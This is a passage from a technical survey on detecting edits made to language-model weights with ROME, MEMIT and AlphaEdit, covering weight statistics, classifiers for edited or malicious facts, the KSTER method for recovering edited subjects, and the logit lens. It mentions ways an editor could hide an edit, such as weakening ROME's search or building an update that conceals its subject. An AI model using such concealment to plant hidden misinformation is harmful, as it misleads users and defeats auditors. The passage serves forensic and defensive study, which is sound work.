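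ROME can raise this average because every column of its update is a multiple of the same vector. Column $j$ of $\Delta W$ is $r_*$ times the $j$-th entry of $C^{-1}k_*$, divided by the usual denominator. The sign of that entry determines whether the edit moves column $j$ of $W$ in the direction of $r_*$ or in the opposite direction. For example, the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0. Adding $(1, 1)$ to both gives $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, with a cosine of 0.8. Adding $(1, 1)$ to the first and subtracting it from the second gives $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, with a cosine of −0.89.

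The change in the average depends on how many pairs the update pushes in the same direction. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Youssef and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the update's columns point the same way. An 80–20 split means that 68 per cent of all pairs are pushed in the same direction and 32 per cent in opposite directions, so the average rises. In Llama 3 8B the split is about 50–50, so the two kinds of pair are equally common and their effects cancel.

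The measurements fit this account. The experiment used 100 successful edits for each of 31 CounterFact relations, each made in a separate copy of the model. In GPT-2 XL, the average similarity was 0.000091 before editing. Edits to the twin-cities relation had the largest effect, raising it to 0.0179, more than 175 times the unedited value. Even the relation with the smallest effect reached about 60 times that value. In GPT-J, the largest average increase was more than 25 times, for edits about what something is named after. Llama 3 showed no significant increase for any relation.

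The headline figure for GPT-J overstates how conspicuous a typical edit is. The average for the naming relation was 0.0053, but the standard deviation was 0.0255, nearly five times as large. A single outlier of about 0.26 among the 100 edits would produce both numbers if the other 99 averaged about 0.0028, or 14 times the unedited value. Two other relations have a similarly inflated spread. The outliers may come from near-zero denominators, which sometimes make an update very large when the subject is the first token of the prompt. For the remaining 28 relations, the average was between 8 and 15 times the unedited value, which is still a clear signal.

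To find the altered layer, an investigator would compute the score for every layer and look for one whose score is far from the rest. Youssef and colleagues compared the scores of edited matrices with those of the original matrices from all layers and found them easy to tell apart in the two GPT models. They report averages, not error rates, so it is unknown how often an ordinary layer would be mistaken for an edited one or a weak edit would go undetected. Results on a second dataset, with relations such as the founder of a hotel chain or the director of a film, followed the same pattern.

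It is less clear why the signs are lopsided in one family of models and balanced in another. The nonlinear function in the MLP may play a part. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, it turns most negative inputs into small negative outputs, so many entries of a key share a sign, while Llama 3 multiplies two vectors entry by entry and gets a more even mixture. But the row of the update is $C^{-1}k_*$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ could remove such a pattern from the key or create a new one. Whatever the cause, a normal score in a Llama model is no evidence that the model is clean, and testing the method only on the GPT models would not have revealed this limit.

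### Removing the largest pieces

The published version of Youssef and colleagues' paper adds a test that also gives a signal in Llama 3, though a weaker one. The test relies on a strong edit being among the largest components in the singular value decomposition of $W'$. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component's direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update's direction. In GPT-J, the average is 0.77 for the largest component and 0.45 for the second. In Llama 3, the edit is spread across more components, and none of the top 15 averages more than 0.37.

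The test removes the $k$ largest pieces from the matrix, for every $k$ from 0 to 15, and puts each of the 16 results back into the model. The removal is used here only to disturb the model, though it can also serve as a repair. Youssef and colleagues had each of the 16 versions continue 100 random passages from Wikipedia by five tokens, always choosing the most probable token, and counted the distinct continuations of each passage. The count can range from 1, if removing pieces never changes the continuation, to 16, if every version produces a different one.

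GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 distinct continuations per passage with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited weights. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

The passages have nothing to do with the edited fact. If the edit had no effect on unrelated text and were confined to its own piece, removing that piece would hardly change the count. The higher count therefore means that the edit affects unrelated text somewhat, that it has mixed with pieces the model needs for ordinary text, or both. The test can't separate these explanations. But the investigator doesn't have to guess the fact, so this is one of the few detection methods that need neither the original weights nor a list of suspected facts.

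Using this test to find the altered layer takes some care. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* credits Youssef and colleagues with identifying edited weights from random inputs, but the experiment compared averages for edited matrices with averages for the same matrices before editing. An investigator with only one model doesn't have that baseline and would have to compare each layer with the others. Even without an edit, layers may differ in how much removing large pieces disturbs them. Running the test on all 28 layers of GPT-J would take about 42,000 short continuations, which is feasible. It would be harder to decide whether a count of 1.84 in one layer of Llama 3 is high enough to report, particularly since that is an average over many edits and a single edit may fall well below it.

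The test as it stands would probably miss an AlphaEdit edit. Youssef and colleagues recovered the original answers best when they removed 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, so removing 15 would leave most of the edit in place.

### Classifiers that test one fact at a time

Other work examines the model's behavior when it answers. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to judge whether an answer comes from the model's original training or from a later edit. The investigator supplies a prompt about the suspect fact, and the program records the last layer's hidden state for the prompt's last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. These go into AdaBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees and trains each new tree with extra weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

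To get labelled examples, the researchers edited 1,000 facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with each of four methods, using two datasets. The methods were ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, the last two of which train a separate network to predict the weight change for each new fact. The researchers kept only edits that also worked on a reworded prompt, and they used reworded prompts throughout, because an investigator wouldn't know the editor's exact wording. They trained the classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. Its scores on other facts appear below as F1 out of 100, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that are really edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that get flagged).

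| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| No edit (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

The control row comes from running the same facts through the unedited model. Scores near 50 in that row mean the classifier wasn't just relying on a difference between the two sets of facts.

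ROME edits are the easiest to detect, most likely because ROME makes the model give the new answer a much higher probability than it gives most facts it learned in training. Detection from output probabilities alone reached an F1 of 96.4 for ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE, so an investigator who can see these probabilities loses little by not having the weights. An editor might be able to evade this kind of detection by stopping ROME's search for a value earlier and accepting a lower probability for the new answer.

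The classifier doesn't need examples of edits in the suspect model. The researchers trained it on edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, then tested it on edits to instruction-tuned versions of those models. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on zsRE, the F1 was 95, compared with 96.6 when training and test edits came from the same model. When the dataset changed as well, the scores for ROME edits stayed between 82.7 and 90.8. An investigator can therefore make their own training set from the public base model, if they know which one it is.

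Those results assume that the investigator also knows the editing method, a limitation that *Has this Fact been Edited?* acknowledges. In 2026, Mao and colleagues confirmed that a light classifier can detect ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy, but they found that such classifiers need separate training for each editing method and generalise poorly to methods outside their training data. In the earlier results, a classifier trained on MALMEN edits from zsRE scored only 6.8 on MALMEN edits from CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, so even a change of dataset can make detection fail when the traces are subtle. An investigator could train one classifier per known method and run them all, but this wouldn't help with an unpublished method.

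A high F1 score can also overstate how useful the classifier is for searching. For ROME edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, precision was 91.2 per cent and recall 90.2 per cent. If half of the test facts were edited, as the control scores suggest, these figures imply that the classifier flagged about 9 per cent of the unedited facts. If an investigator ran all 21,919 CounterFact records through it to find a single edit, the edited fact would probably be flagged, along with about 1,900 false alarms. That is a useful reduction, but the investigator would still have to check the flagged facts by other means. If the edited fact isn't among the records, all the flagged facts would be false alarms.

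Detecting an edit doesn't show whether it was malicious, so Li and colleagues tried to classify edits by type. They used 1,432 examples, 70 per cent of them for training, in six classes: misinformation, bias, offensive content, misleading behaviour, harmless factual updates and unedited facts. Five of their eight classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network, use the last token's hidden state in the last layer. The other three are for models whose internals aren't accessible. They apply BERT, an older language model that is good at classifying text, to the query and the answer, and some versions also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

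The average F1 was 74.5 over 92 trials on four models. Li and colleagues call this decent but say that an error rate of about a quarter is still a significant risk. The three editing methods were UnKE, GRACE (which stores edits outside the model's weights) and a form of fine-tuning. None of the trials used ROME, so the result may not apply to rank-one edits.

These classifiers may also not learn much about editing. For Qwen2.5-7B edited by fine-tuning, the best of the eight was the version of BERT that reads only text, with an F1 of 82.1. A classifier given only a question and an offensive answer can label the pair as offensive without detecting any trace of an edit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers don't make full use of the available features to separate edited from unedited knowledge. This may not matter for warning users about harmful answers, but it makes the classifiers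 less useful for finding out whether somebody altered the model.

Both kinds of classifier need prompts about suspect facts, so someone with an unfamiliar model and no particular facts to suspect has to examine the weights instead.

### From two vectors to a changed answer

Suppose an investigator has learned from the weights that someone edited the model, and that the change is a rank-one matrix in the MLP of a known layer. These findings don't depend much on what the edit was about. In GPT-2 XL, edits to a person's mother tongue gave an average column similarity of 0.0060, and edits to a person's occupation gave 0.0067. The score is high for both, but it varied by nearly 0.003 within each group, so it would be useless for telling them apart.

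An investigator can detect an edit by finding a single weight that differs from the original, but identifying what changed means working out how the update affects the model's behavior on every possible prompt. In GPT-J, the update $\Delta W$ has 4,096 × 16,384 entries, or about 67 million. Because its rank is one, a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 16,384 determine all of them. One of these numbers is redundant, since doubling the column and halving the row gives the same matrix, so the edit comes down to 20,479 numbers. None of them stands for "Eiffel Tower" or "Rome". The sign is also ambiguous, because flipping the sign of both vectors leaves the matrix unchanged. Until the investigator finds a key that matches the row, they can't tell whether the edit pushes outputs along the column or against it.

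Consider what the row does. When any key $k$ enters the edited matrix, the output is

$$W'k = Wk + \alpha(k)\, r_*, \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The number $\alpha(k)$ measures how well the key $k$ matches the edit. It is 1 for the subject's own key and 0 for a key the edit doesn't affect. In the worked example with three-entry keys, the key $(1, 0, 0)$ gives $\alpha = 0.25$, so it receives a quarter of the value change. An investigator who has the update can compute its effect on any key exactly. But the model computes keys from text through all the layers below the edited one, and nobody has a formula for recovering the words from a key. The investigator has to choose a text, run the model and measure the match. GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, which is too many to test.

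The column has the opposite problem, because it acts through later layers. In GPT-J, more than 20 layers follow the one that ROME edits by default. The edited matrix adds the same vector at the token "Tower" whether the prompt asks about the tower's city, its height or its architect. Which of these answers changes depends on what attention in the later layers passes to the end of the prompt. The relation therefore shows up only when the model processes a particular question, and isn't stored as a separate item in the update.

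ROME's formula makes an edit much easier to identify than an arbitrary change to the weights, for which the task might be close to hopeless. The row of 16,384 numbers has to be proportional to $C^{-1}k_*$ for some subject. An investigator who has $C$ can work out the key's direction from the row and compare it with the keys of known subjects. CounterFact contains 20,391 subjects and 749 objects, so if the edit came from that set, one short run of the model per subject covers all the candidates for the row. Sun and colleagues use this structure to recover both subjects and prompts. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of documents leaves no such formula behind, and the investigator would not know what kind of candidates to test.

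To test candidate subjects with the ROME formula, the investigator needs to know, or guess, that the editor used ROME. A rank-one change in a middle layer doesn't prove this. An AlphaEdit update for a single fact is also rank one in each matrix it touches, and the ROME formula would give the wrong direction for it. If the true subject is on the list of candidates, the investigator can try the formula of each known method and see which one makes a candidate stand out. Even a complete match doesn't show which prompts the model now answers differently. The formula gives the size of the change to the layer's output at any token the investigator tests, but the model's answer also depends on the later layers, so the investigator has to run the prompt to find it.

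## How to recover the subject when the original weights are available

Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones leaves the investigator with a column and a row, and the row carries the subject. ROME's formula makes the row proportional to $C^{-1}k_*$, so multiplying the update by the key covariance $C$ cancels the inverse:

$$\Delta W\,C = \frac{r_*\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

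The column is the same as before, but the row now points along the subject's key, which the investigator can compare with the keys of candidate subjects. This is the first stage of KSTER, the attack that Sun and colleagues describe. (The name is short for "key space reconstruction then entropy reduction", and the second stage looks for the relation.)

### The calculation for one edit

For a single ROME edit, the procedure has four steps:

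1. Run the original model over ordinary text and average $kk^{\top}$ over the keys that enter the altered matrix. This gives an estimate of $C$.
2. Compute $\Delta W\,C$ and its singular value decomposition. Keep the leading right singular vector $v_1$, which is the row scaled to length one.
3. Put each candidate subject $s$ into the same generic prompt, run the original model up to the altered layer, and record the key $k_s$ at the subject's last token.
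4. Score each candidate by the absolute cosine between its key and $v_1$, and rank the candidates by score:

$$\rho(s) = \frac{|v_1^{\top}k_s|}{\|k_s\|}.$$

The score does not depend on the sign of $v_1$, which stays unknown until a candidate subject matches. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by the matching subject's key then gives the value change $r_*$ with the correct sign and length.

The worked example with three-entry keys shows what happens without the correction. The true key is $(2, 1, 0)$, and the update's row is $(1, 2, 0)$. Multiplying that row by $C$, which has 4, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, gives $(4, 2, 0)$. Suppose the list holds the true subject and two wrong subjects, whose keys are $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$. The key $(1, 0, 0)$ lies in the direction where ordinary keys are large.

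| Candidate's key | Cosine with the raw row $(1, 2, 0)$ | Cosine with the corrected row $(4, 2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1, 0)$, the true subject | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| $(1, 2, 0)$ | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The raw row matches the wrong candidate perfectly, but after the correction the true subject scores highest. The third candidate's score also doubles to 0.89, although the edit has little to do with it. Real keys may share a large common component in the same way, so a high score is weak evidence until the investigator compares it with the other candidates' scores.

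In the example, choosing the subject that the edit affects most would also give the wrong answer. The update adds $(0, 4)$ to the output for the true key and $(0, 5)$ to the output for $(1, 2, 0)$, so it changes the output more for an unintended subject than for the one the editor chose. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) studies the coefficient behind this effect, which is the same as the match $\alpha(k)$ between a key and an edit. The coefficient can be written as a dot product between two "whitened" keys, which are keys multiplied by $C^{-1/2}$ so that ordinary keys are about equally large in every direction. The whitened true key is $(1, 1, 0)$ and the whitened wrong key is $(0.5, 2, 0)$. Their dot product is 2.5, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the true one, gives 1.25. An edit leaves another subject's output unchanged only if the two whitened keys are at right angles. The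 coefficient can exceed 1, but the cosine between a key and the corrected row can't, and it equals 1 only when the key points exactly along that row.

### Several edits at once

Most of Sun and colleagues' experiments use MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which write many facts together. For MEMIT, the step that isolates the keys is the identity

$$K_1^{\top}(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1} = (I + K_1^{\top}C^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^{\top}C^{-1}.$$

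Multiplying both sides of the identity by $I + K_1^{\top}C^{-1}K_1$ on the left and by $C + K_1K_1^{\top}$ on the right confirms it, since both sides become $K_1^{\top} + K_1^{\top}C^{-1}K_1K_1^{\top}$. With the identity applied, the update ends in $C^{-1}$, so multiplying on the right by $C$ cancels it. Every row of $\Delta W\,C$ is then a weighted sum of the edited subjects' keys.

The decomposition now has $N$ nonzero singular values for $N$ edits. Its right singular vectors span the same space as the keys, but each vector is usually a mixture of several subjects, so comparing candidates with one vector at a time wouldn't work. KSTER instead measures how much of a candidate's key lies in the whole space. With the $N$ vectors as the columns of $V_N$, the score is

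$$\rho(s) = \frac{\|V_N^{\top}k_s\|}{\|k_s\|},$$

and the program returns the $N$ subjects with the highest scores. For $N = 1$ this is the absolute cosine again. Because MEMIT alters several layers, KSTER uses the shallowest of them. No layer below it has changed, so the original model produces the same keys there as it did for the editor.

For an AlphaEdit update, the investigator skips the multiplication by $C$ and instead applies $P$ to each candidate's key, because the update's rows already lie in the space of the projected keys $Pk$. The part of a key that $P$ removes has no effect on the update, and Sun and colleagues prove that nobody can recover it from the update alone. The investigator therefore could not tell apart two subjects whose keys differ only in that part.

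### Why a generic prompt is enough

The investigator doesn't know the editor's prompt, but this matters little. These models process text from left to right, so words after the subject can't influence the key at its last token, and words before it have only a small influence. Sun and colleagues put ten well-known people, including Marie Curie and Alan Turing, into ten prompts about topics such as birthplace, religion and employer. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the subject's own tokens received more than half of the attention in every prompt, and the same person's keys were very similar across prompts.

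The main experiments use the prompt "The mother tongue of {} is" for every candidate, whatever the edit was about. Sun and colleagues also tried four other prompts, including one that asks how many US dollars the subject earns each year, which makes no sense for a town or a film. With 100 edits in a batch, they found between 93 and 99 per cent of the edited subjects with each of the five prompts, on every model and dataset. ROME averages the key over random prefixes, which should also help a generic prompt work because it removes most traces of any particular wording from $k_*$. Gupta and colleagues' variant, p-ROME, takes the key from the editing prompt alone, so its edits might match a generic prompt a little less closely.

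First tokens have unusual keys, so an investigator should keep the extra token that some models normally receive in front of the text, and with other models put at least one word before the subject. Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b seemed exempt from the trouble these keys cause, but only because they normally receive the extra token. When Yang and colleagues removed it, the edits that had wrecked GPT-2 XL and GPT-J wrecked these models too. One of the five generic prompts begins with the subject but still worked on GPT-J, probably because most subjects have several tokens and the key comes from the last.

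### How often it finds the right subjects

Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each run they drew 10, 50 or 100 facts at random from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE and edited them in one batch. The subjects of those 2,000 records made up the candidate list. Recall is the share of edited subjects that appear among the top $N$ candidates, averaged over five runs.

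Recall was between 93 and 100 per cent across all batch sizes, and was lowest for batches of 50 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5. The table gives the results for batches of 100, along with those of a baseline that uses only the models' outputs.

| Model and dataset | MEMIT, weights | MEMIT, outputs only | AlphaEdit, weights | AlphaEdit, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 95% | 88% | 96% | 86% |
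| GPT-J, zsRE | 99% | 92% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 99% | 68% | 99% | 45% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 99% | 69% | 99% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 94% | 59% | 95% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 98% | 58% | 99% | 55% |

Picking 100 names at random from the list would find 5 per cent of the edited subjects. Since the program returns as many names as there are edits, a recall of 95 per cent means that about five of the 100 names are wrong, and the program doesn't indicate which. The missed subjects still rank close to the first 100, at least in Llama 3. In another set of runs with 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the true subjects had an average rank of 50.8, compared with 50.5 for a perfect ranking. An investigator who checks a few names beyond the first 100 would therefore probably find the rest.

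The baseline gives the original and edited models the same generic question about each candidate subject and measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token probabilities. It then selects the $N$ candidates with the largest divergence. With only ten edits, it found between 70 and 98 per cent of the edited subjects, which is close to KSTER on GPT-J but clearly worse on the other two models in most cases. It does worse in larger batches, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the overlapping effects of many edits on the outputs.

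The comparison is a little unfair to output-only methods. The baseline uses a question about a subject's mother tongue even if the edit changed where a company has its headquarters. In such cases, it can succeed only if the edit also changes answers to that unrelated question. Asking several questions about each candidate would take more compute but might work considerably better.

KSTER found the subject of every ROME edit on all three models and both datasets, but the test covered only 30 edits, from five single-edit runs for each combination of model and dataset. A true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent is still compatible with that result. The output-only baseline missed just one of the 30, on Qwen2.5 with zsRE, so there is no good evidence that access to the weights improves the ranking for a single edit. Some confidence in KSTER is still reasonable, because a single edit is mathematically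 the simplest case for the method, and its results with batches of ten are nearly as good.

Edited subjects can also be recovered from the combined change left by successive edits. Sun and colleagues applied up to ten batches of 100 edits one after another and analysed only the total change. Recall stayed between 94 and 100 per cent. This is less impressive for the longest sequences, because 1,000 edited subjects are half of a list of 2,000, so random guessing would already find 50 per cent of them.

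### How large the list can be

A list of 2,000 names that certainly contains the answer is generous to the investigator. To make the search more realistic, Sun and colleagues padded the list with names from IMDb, the film database, until it held ten million candidates. With 100 MEMIT edits, this barely affected recall:

| Model and dataset | 2,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 10 million candidates |
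|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 98% | 97% | 96% |

This is probably the most useful result for an investigator, because the list of names can be very broad and doesn't require clever guesses. The computation is manageable, since each name needs only one short prompt and the model can stop at the altered layer. MEMIT's changes to GPT-J start at layer 3 of 28, so each prompt runs through only a small part of the model.

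The padding makes the test easier than it could be. IMDb supplies the names of people, but many edited subjects are places, companies or bands, whose keys may be easy to distinguish from a person's. The Eiffel Tower is more likely to be confused with other towers, especially as its key comes from the token "Tower". A list of every tower, bridge and monument in an encyclopaedia would test that subject better than another million actors' names. For edits about people, though, ten million names must include many near matches, and the method still worked.

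### How well the investigator has to know $C$

By default, Sun and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the attack on MEMIT performed as well with 100 samples, and performed about the same whether these came from Wikipedia, WikiText or the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. For AlphaEdit, where the samples determine $P$, ten were enough.

An investigator can manage with much less data than an editor uses. One likely reason is that the editor has to invert $C$, and an estimate from too few keys has no inverse. The investigator only multiplies by $C$, so directions that the sample missed cause less error.

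Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error that the method tolerates. Write $C'$ for the estimate, and let $\delta\theta$ be the margin between the edited subjects and the other candidates, measured as a difference between the angles their keys make with the recovered space. The ranking stays correct if

$$\|C' - C\| < \frac{\sin(\delta\theta/2)}{\|C^{-1}V_N\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest singular value. In the worked example with its three candidates, the margin is 26.6 degrees and the right side comes to 0.46. Suppose the estimate is wrong only in the first diagonal entry, whose true value is 4. The theorem then guarantees the right answer for estimates between 3.54 and 4.46. Direct calculation shows that the true subject in fact wins for anything between 2 and about 8.5. Below 2 the key $(1, 2, 0)$ overtakes it, and above 8.5 the key $(1, 0, 0)$ does. The theorem is therefore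 cautious, at least here, which fits the finding that a rough estimate is good enough.

Errors in the update itself may matter more. Rounding and quantisation add small errors to every entry of $\Delta W$, and multiplying by $C$ enlarges those in directions where ordinary keys are large. With noisy weights, it may be better to extract the rank-one part of $\Delta W$ before multiplying its row by $C$. Sun and colleagues compare the weights directly before and after editing, so their experiments don't show how the method performs on a model that the publisher has also quantised or fine-tuned.

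### What the proof assumes

There is also a theorem that KSTER returns exactly the right subjects after a MEMIT edit. It requires that

- the candidate list contains every edited subject
- the edited subjects' keys are linearly independent, and so are their value changes
- $C$ is positive definite, so that it has an inverse
- with the generic prompt, every edited subject's key makes a smaller angle with the space of the editor's keys than any other candidate's key does, by at least some margin $\delta\theta$.

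Linear independence and an invertible $C$ are enough to prove that the decomposition recovers the space of the keys. This proof is the substantial part of the mathematics. The assumption about angles is almost the conclusion itself, since a program that ranks candidates by angle will return the edited subjects if they have the smallest angles. The recall figures are the evidence on whether real subjects are that easy to separate. Recall is sometimes below 100 per cent, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for some edits.

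Linear independence can fail in the ordinary case where two ROME edits change facts about the same subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's city and its architect. Both edits use practically the same key, although Sun and colleagues argue that two edits almost never share a key unless both the subject and the prompt are the same. If small numerical differences push the measured rank to two, the program will return two names, and the second will be wrong.

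### What the investigator has to know beforehand

KSTER needs the weights from before and after the edit. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption strong and often unrealistic, because the original is typically no longer available after a developer edits a model to comply with a request to delete personal data. This objection is fair when the original was never released. It is weaker for an edited copy of a public model, because withdrawing the original doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

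Baser and colleagues propose an alternative, Toketive, that needs only the edited model. It splits the words of a prompt into unusual tokens, which can bypass the edit and bring back the old answer. However, it starts from a prompt about a particular fact, so it can test a suspected edit but doesn't replace a search over subjects when the investigator has no idea what the edit was about.

Subtracting the original weights shows which layer was edited, but the investigator also has to know or guess the editing method. The rows of an AlphaEdit update lie in directions where $C$ is close to zero, so applying the ROME correction to them would remove most of the signal.

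An editor who expects this kind of analysis can build an update that hides its subject, so even a clear match doesn't prove what the editor intended.

### When the subject is not on the list

All published recall figures come from lists that contained the true subject. Sun and colleagues describe the reliance on prepared lists as a limitation of their method. KSTER returns $N$ names even if the true subject is not on the list.

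An investigator can use the original model to check whether the edited subject is likely to be on the candidate list. For a few hundred known subjects, they could compute the averaged key that ROME would use and compare it with the key from the generic prompt, and with the keys of all the other subjects. If, to use invented numbers, true matches typically scored above 0.9 and the best wrong candidates stayed below 0.7, a top score of 0.65 would be good reason to think that the subject isn't on the list. The real numbers will depend on the model and the layer, and the two groups of scores may overlap, in which case the check would be inconclusive.

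The obvious next step is to try a longer list of candidates, which the IMDb test suggests would reduce accuracy only slightly. The list should include different forms of the same name, because the key comes from the last token and "Eiffel Tower" and "Tour Eiffel" end differently. If most of the highest-scoring wrong candidates are towers, or names with the same last word, the true subject may be similar, so the investigator could add more subjects of that kind and search again. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works.

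A more ambitious approach would search, without a list of candidates, for a text whose key fits the recovered direction. Sun and colleagues suggest that future attacks might use gradients for this. Text consists of separate tokens, so the search can't move smoothly from one name to a slightly better one, and it might end with a meaningless string whose key happens to match. Baser and colleagues mention a related method, TULA-DR, which reconstructs text that a model has unlearned by solving an optimisation problem over the weight difference. Whether it could recover a subject's name from a single rank-one update is an open question.

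Until such a method exists, an investigator whose list of candidates doesn't include the subject has a direction but no name. They can still use the direction to test any name that comes up later, for instance in a user's complaint. A private individual whose data the developer wanted to hide is harder to find than the Eiffel Tower because they are less likely to be on the list, though a list of ten million names may well include people with common names.

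## How to recover the new answer from the edited weights

An investigator who has both sets of weights and has found the subject can recover the value change by multiplying the update by the subject's key, $\Delta W\,k_* = r_*$. In the worked example, this gives $(0, 4)$. A key from a generic prompt differs slightly from the editor's averaged key, so the result has the right direction but a slightly different length. If the search for the subject failed, the investigator still has the update's column, which equals $r_*$ except for its length and possibly its sign.

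That leaves the problem of getting from the vector to a word.

An investigator who knows the subject of the edit can question the edited model instead of analysing the vector. They don't need to know the relation, because after a ROME edit the model tends to give the new answer whatever they ask about the subject. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J with ROME and then asked about other facts concerning the same subject. If the edit made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, for example, they might ask when Microsoft was founded. The new answer is wrong for all these questions, but the edited model gave it an average probability of 54 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent in the original model. In edited GPT-2 XL, the average was 35 per cent. So if the investigator puts a dozen ordinary questions about the subject to both versions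 of the model, the new answer will probably be the name that only the edited version repeatedly gives by mistake.

*But is it really in Rome* describes an extreme case from a hackathon project, in which a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". Not every edit is this conspicuous. In the post's counts of how often GPT-2 mentioned the old and new answers, Rome came up far more often after the Eiffel Tower edit than Paris had before it, but the pattern for other new answers was less clear.

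### Projecting the value change onto the vocabulary

Without the subject, the investigator has to interpret the column itself, usually with the logit lens. To produce its output, a language model rescales the last hidden state and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one logit per token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the model. For an edit, the investigator would compute $U r_*$ and look at the highest-scoring tokens, then do the same for $-r_*$ if the sign is unknown.

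This can work because the hidden state is a running sum, so whatever one layer adds is still part of the total at the end, unless later layers cancel it. But with ROME, the new answer won't necessarily be among the top tokens. Meng and colleagues find the value by gradient descent on a loss that scores the model's answer at the end of the prompt, after all the later layers have run. Any vector that those layers turn into "Rome" will do, and it need not resemble "Rome" at the layer where it is added, because no term in the loss rewards that.

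The position matters too. ROME makes its change at the token "Tower", and the answer appears several tokens later. The only route between them is attention, which multiplies the vector by matrices of its own on the way. Suppose the worked example has a vocabulary of two words, "Rome" with the row $(1, 0)$ in $U$ and "iron" with the row $(0, 1)$. The logit lens gives the value change $(0, 4)$ a score of 0 for "Rome" and 4 for "iron". Now let attention carry the vector to the end of the prompt through the matrix

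$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the end of the prompt, "Rome" scores 8 and "iron" scores 0. The model answers "Rome", but an investigator who trusted the lens would have recorded "iron".

Real edited models seem to depend on later attention in this way. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) splits the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP, and compares them before and after editing, averaging over the successful edits in a fixed set of 120 from CounterFact. In both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the gain for the new answer. The MLPs added very little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2. This method only describes where the gain appears, without intervening in the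 model, but the result is what we would expect if $r_*$ turns into "Rome" only when later layers process it.

*MicroLens* (2026) reports a related experiment on unedited models. Adding a capital city's logit-lens direction to the prompt's last token, from layer 7 onwards, made Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, name that capital for 90 per cent of the countries tested. A different experiment tried to change facts by swapping one word for another inside the model. In two comparisons, swaps along logit-lens directions succeeded for only 2 and 16 per cent of the items, and random changes of the same size succeeded for at most 1 per cent. So the direction that the output step converts into a word may differ from the one that the middle layers use for that word, and ROME's search could find either.

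### What published tests have found

Nobody seems to have published a test of the logit lens on ROME's value change itself. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* comes closest, applying the lens to the whole hidden state at the subject's last token in Llama3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits. The new answer's probability rises gradually from layer to layer. In the earlier layers, the new answer ranks above the original, even when the prompt contains text meant to bring the original back.

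This is mildly encouraging, but an investigator doesn't know in advance that the candidates are Rome and Paris, so "Rome" has to rank near the top of the whole vocabulary, not just above "Paris". The gradual rise also suggests that the later layers help produce the answer, and a lens applied to $r_*$ alone omits them.

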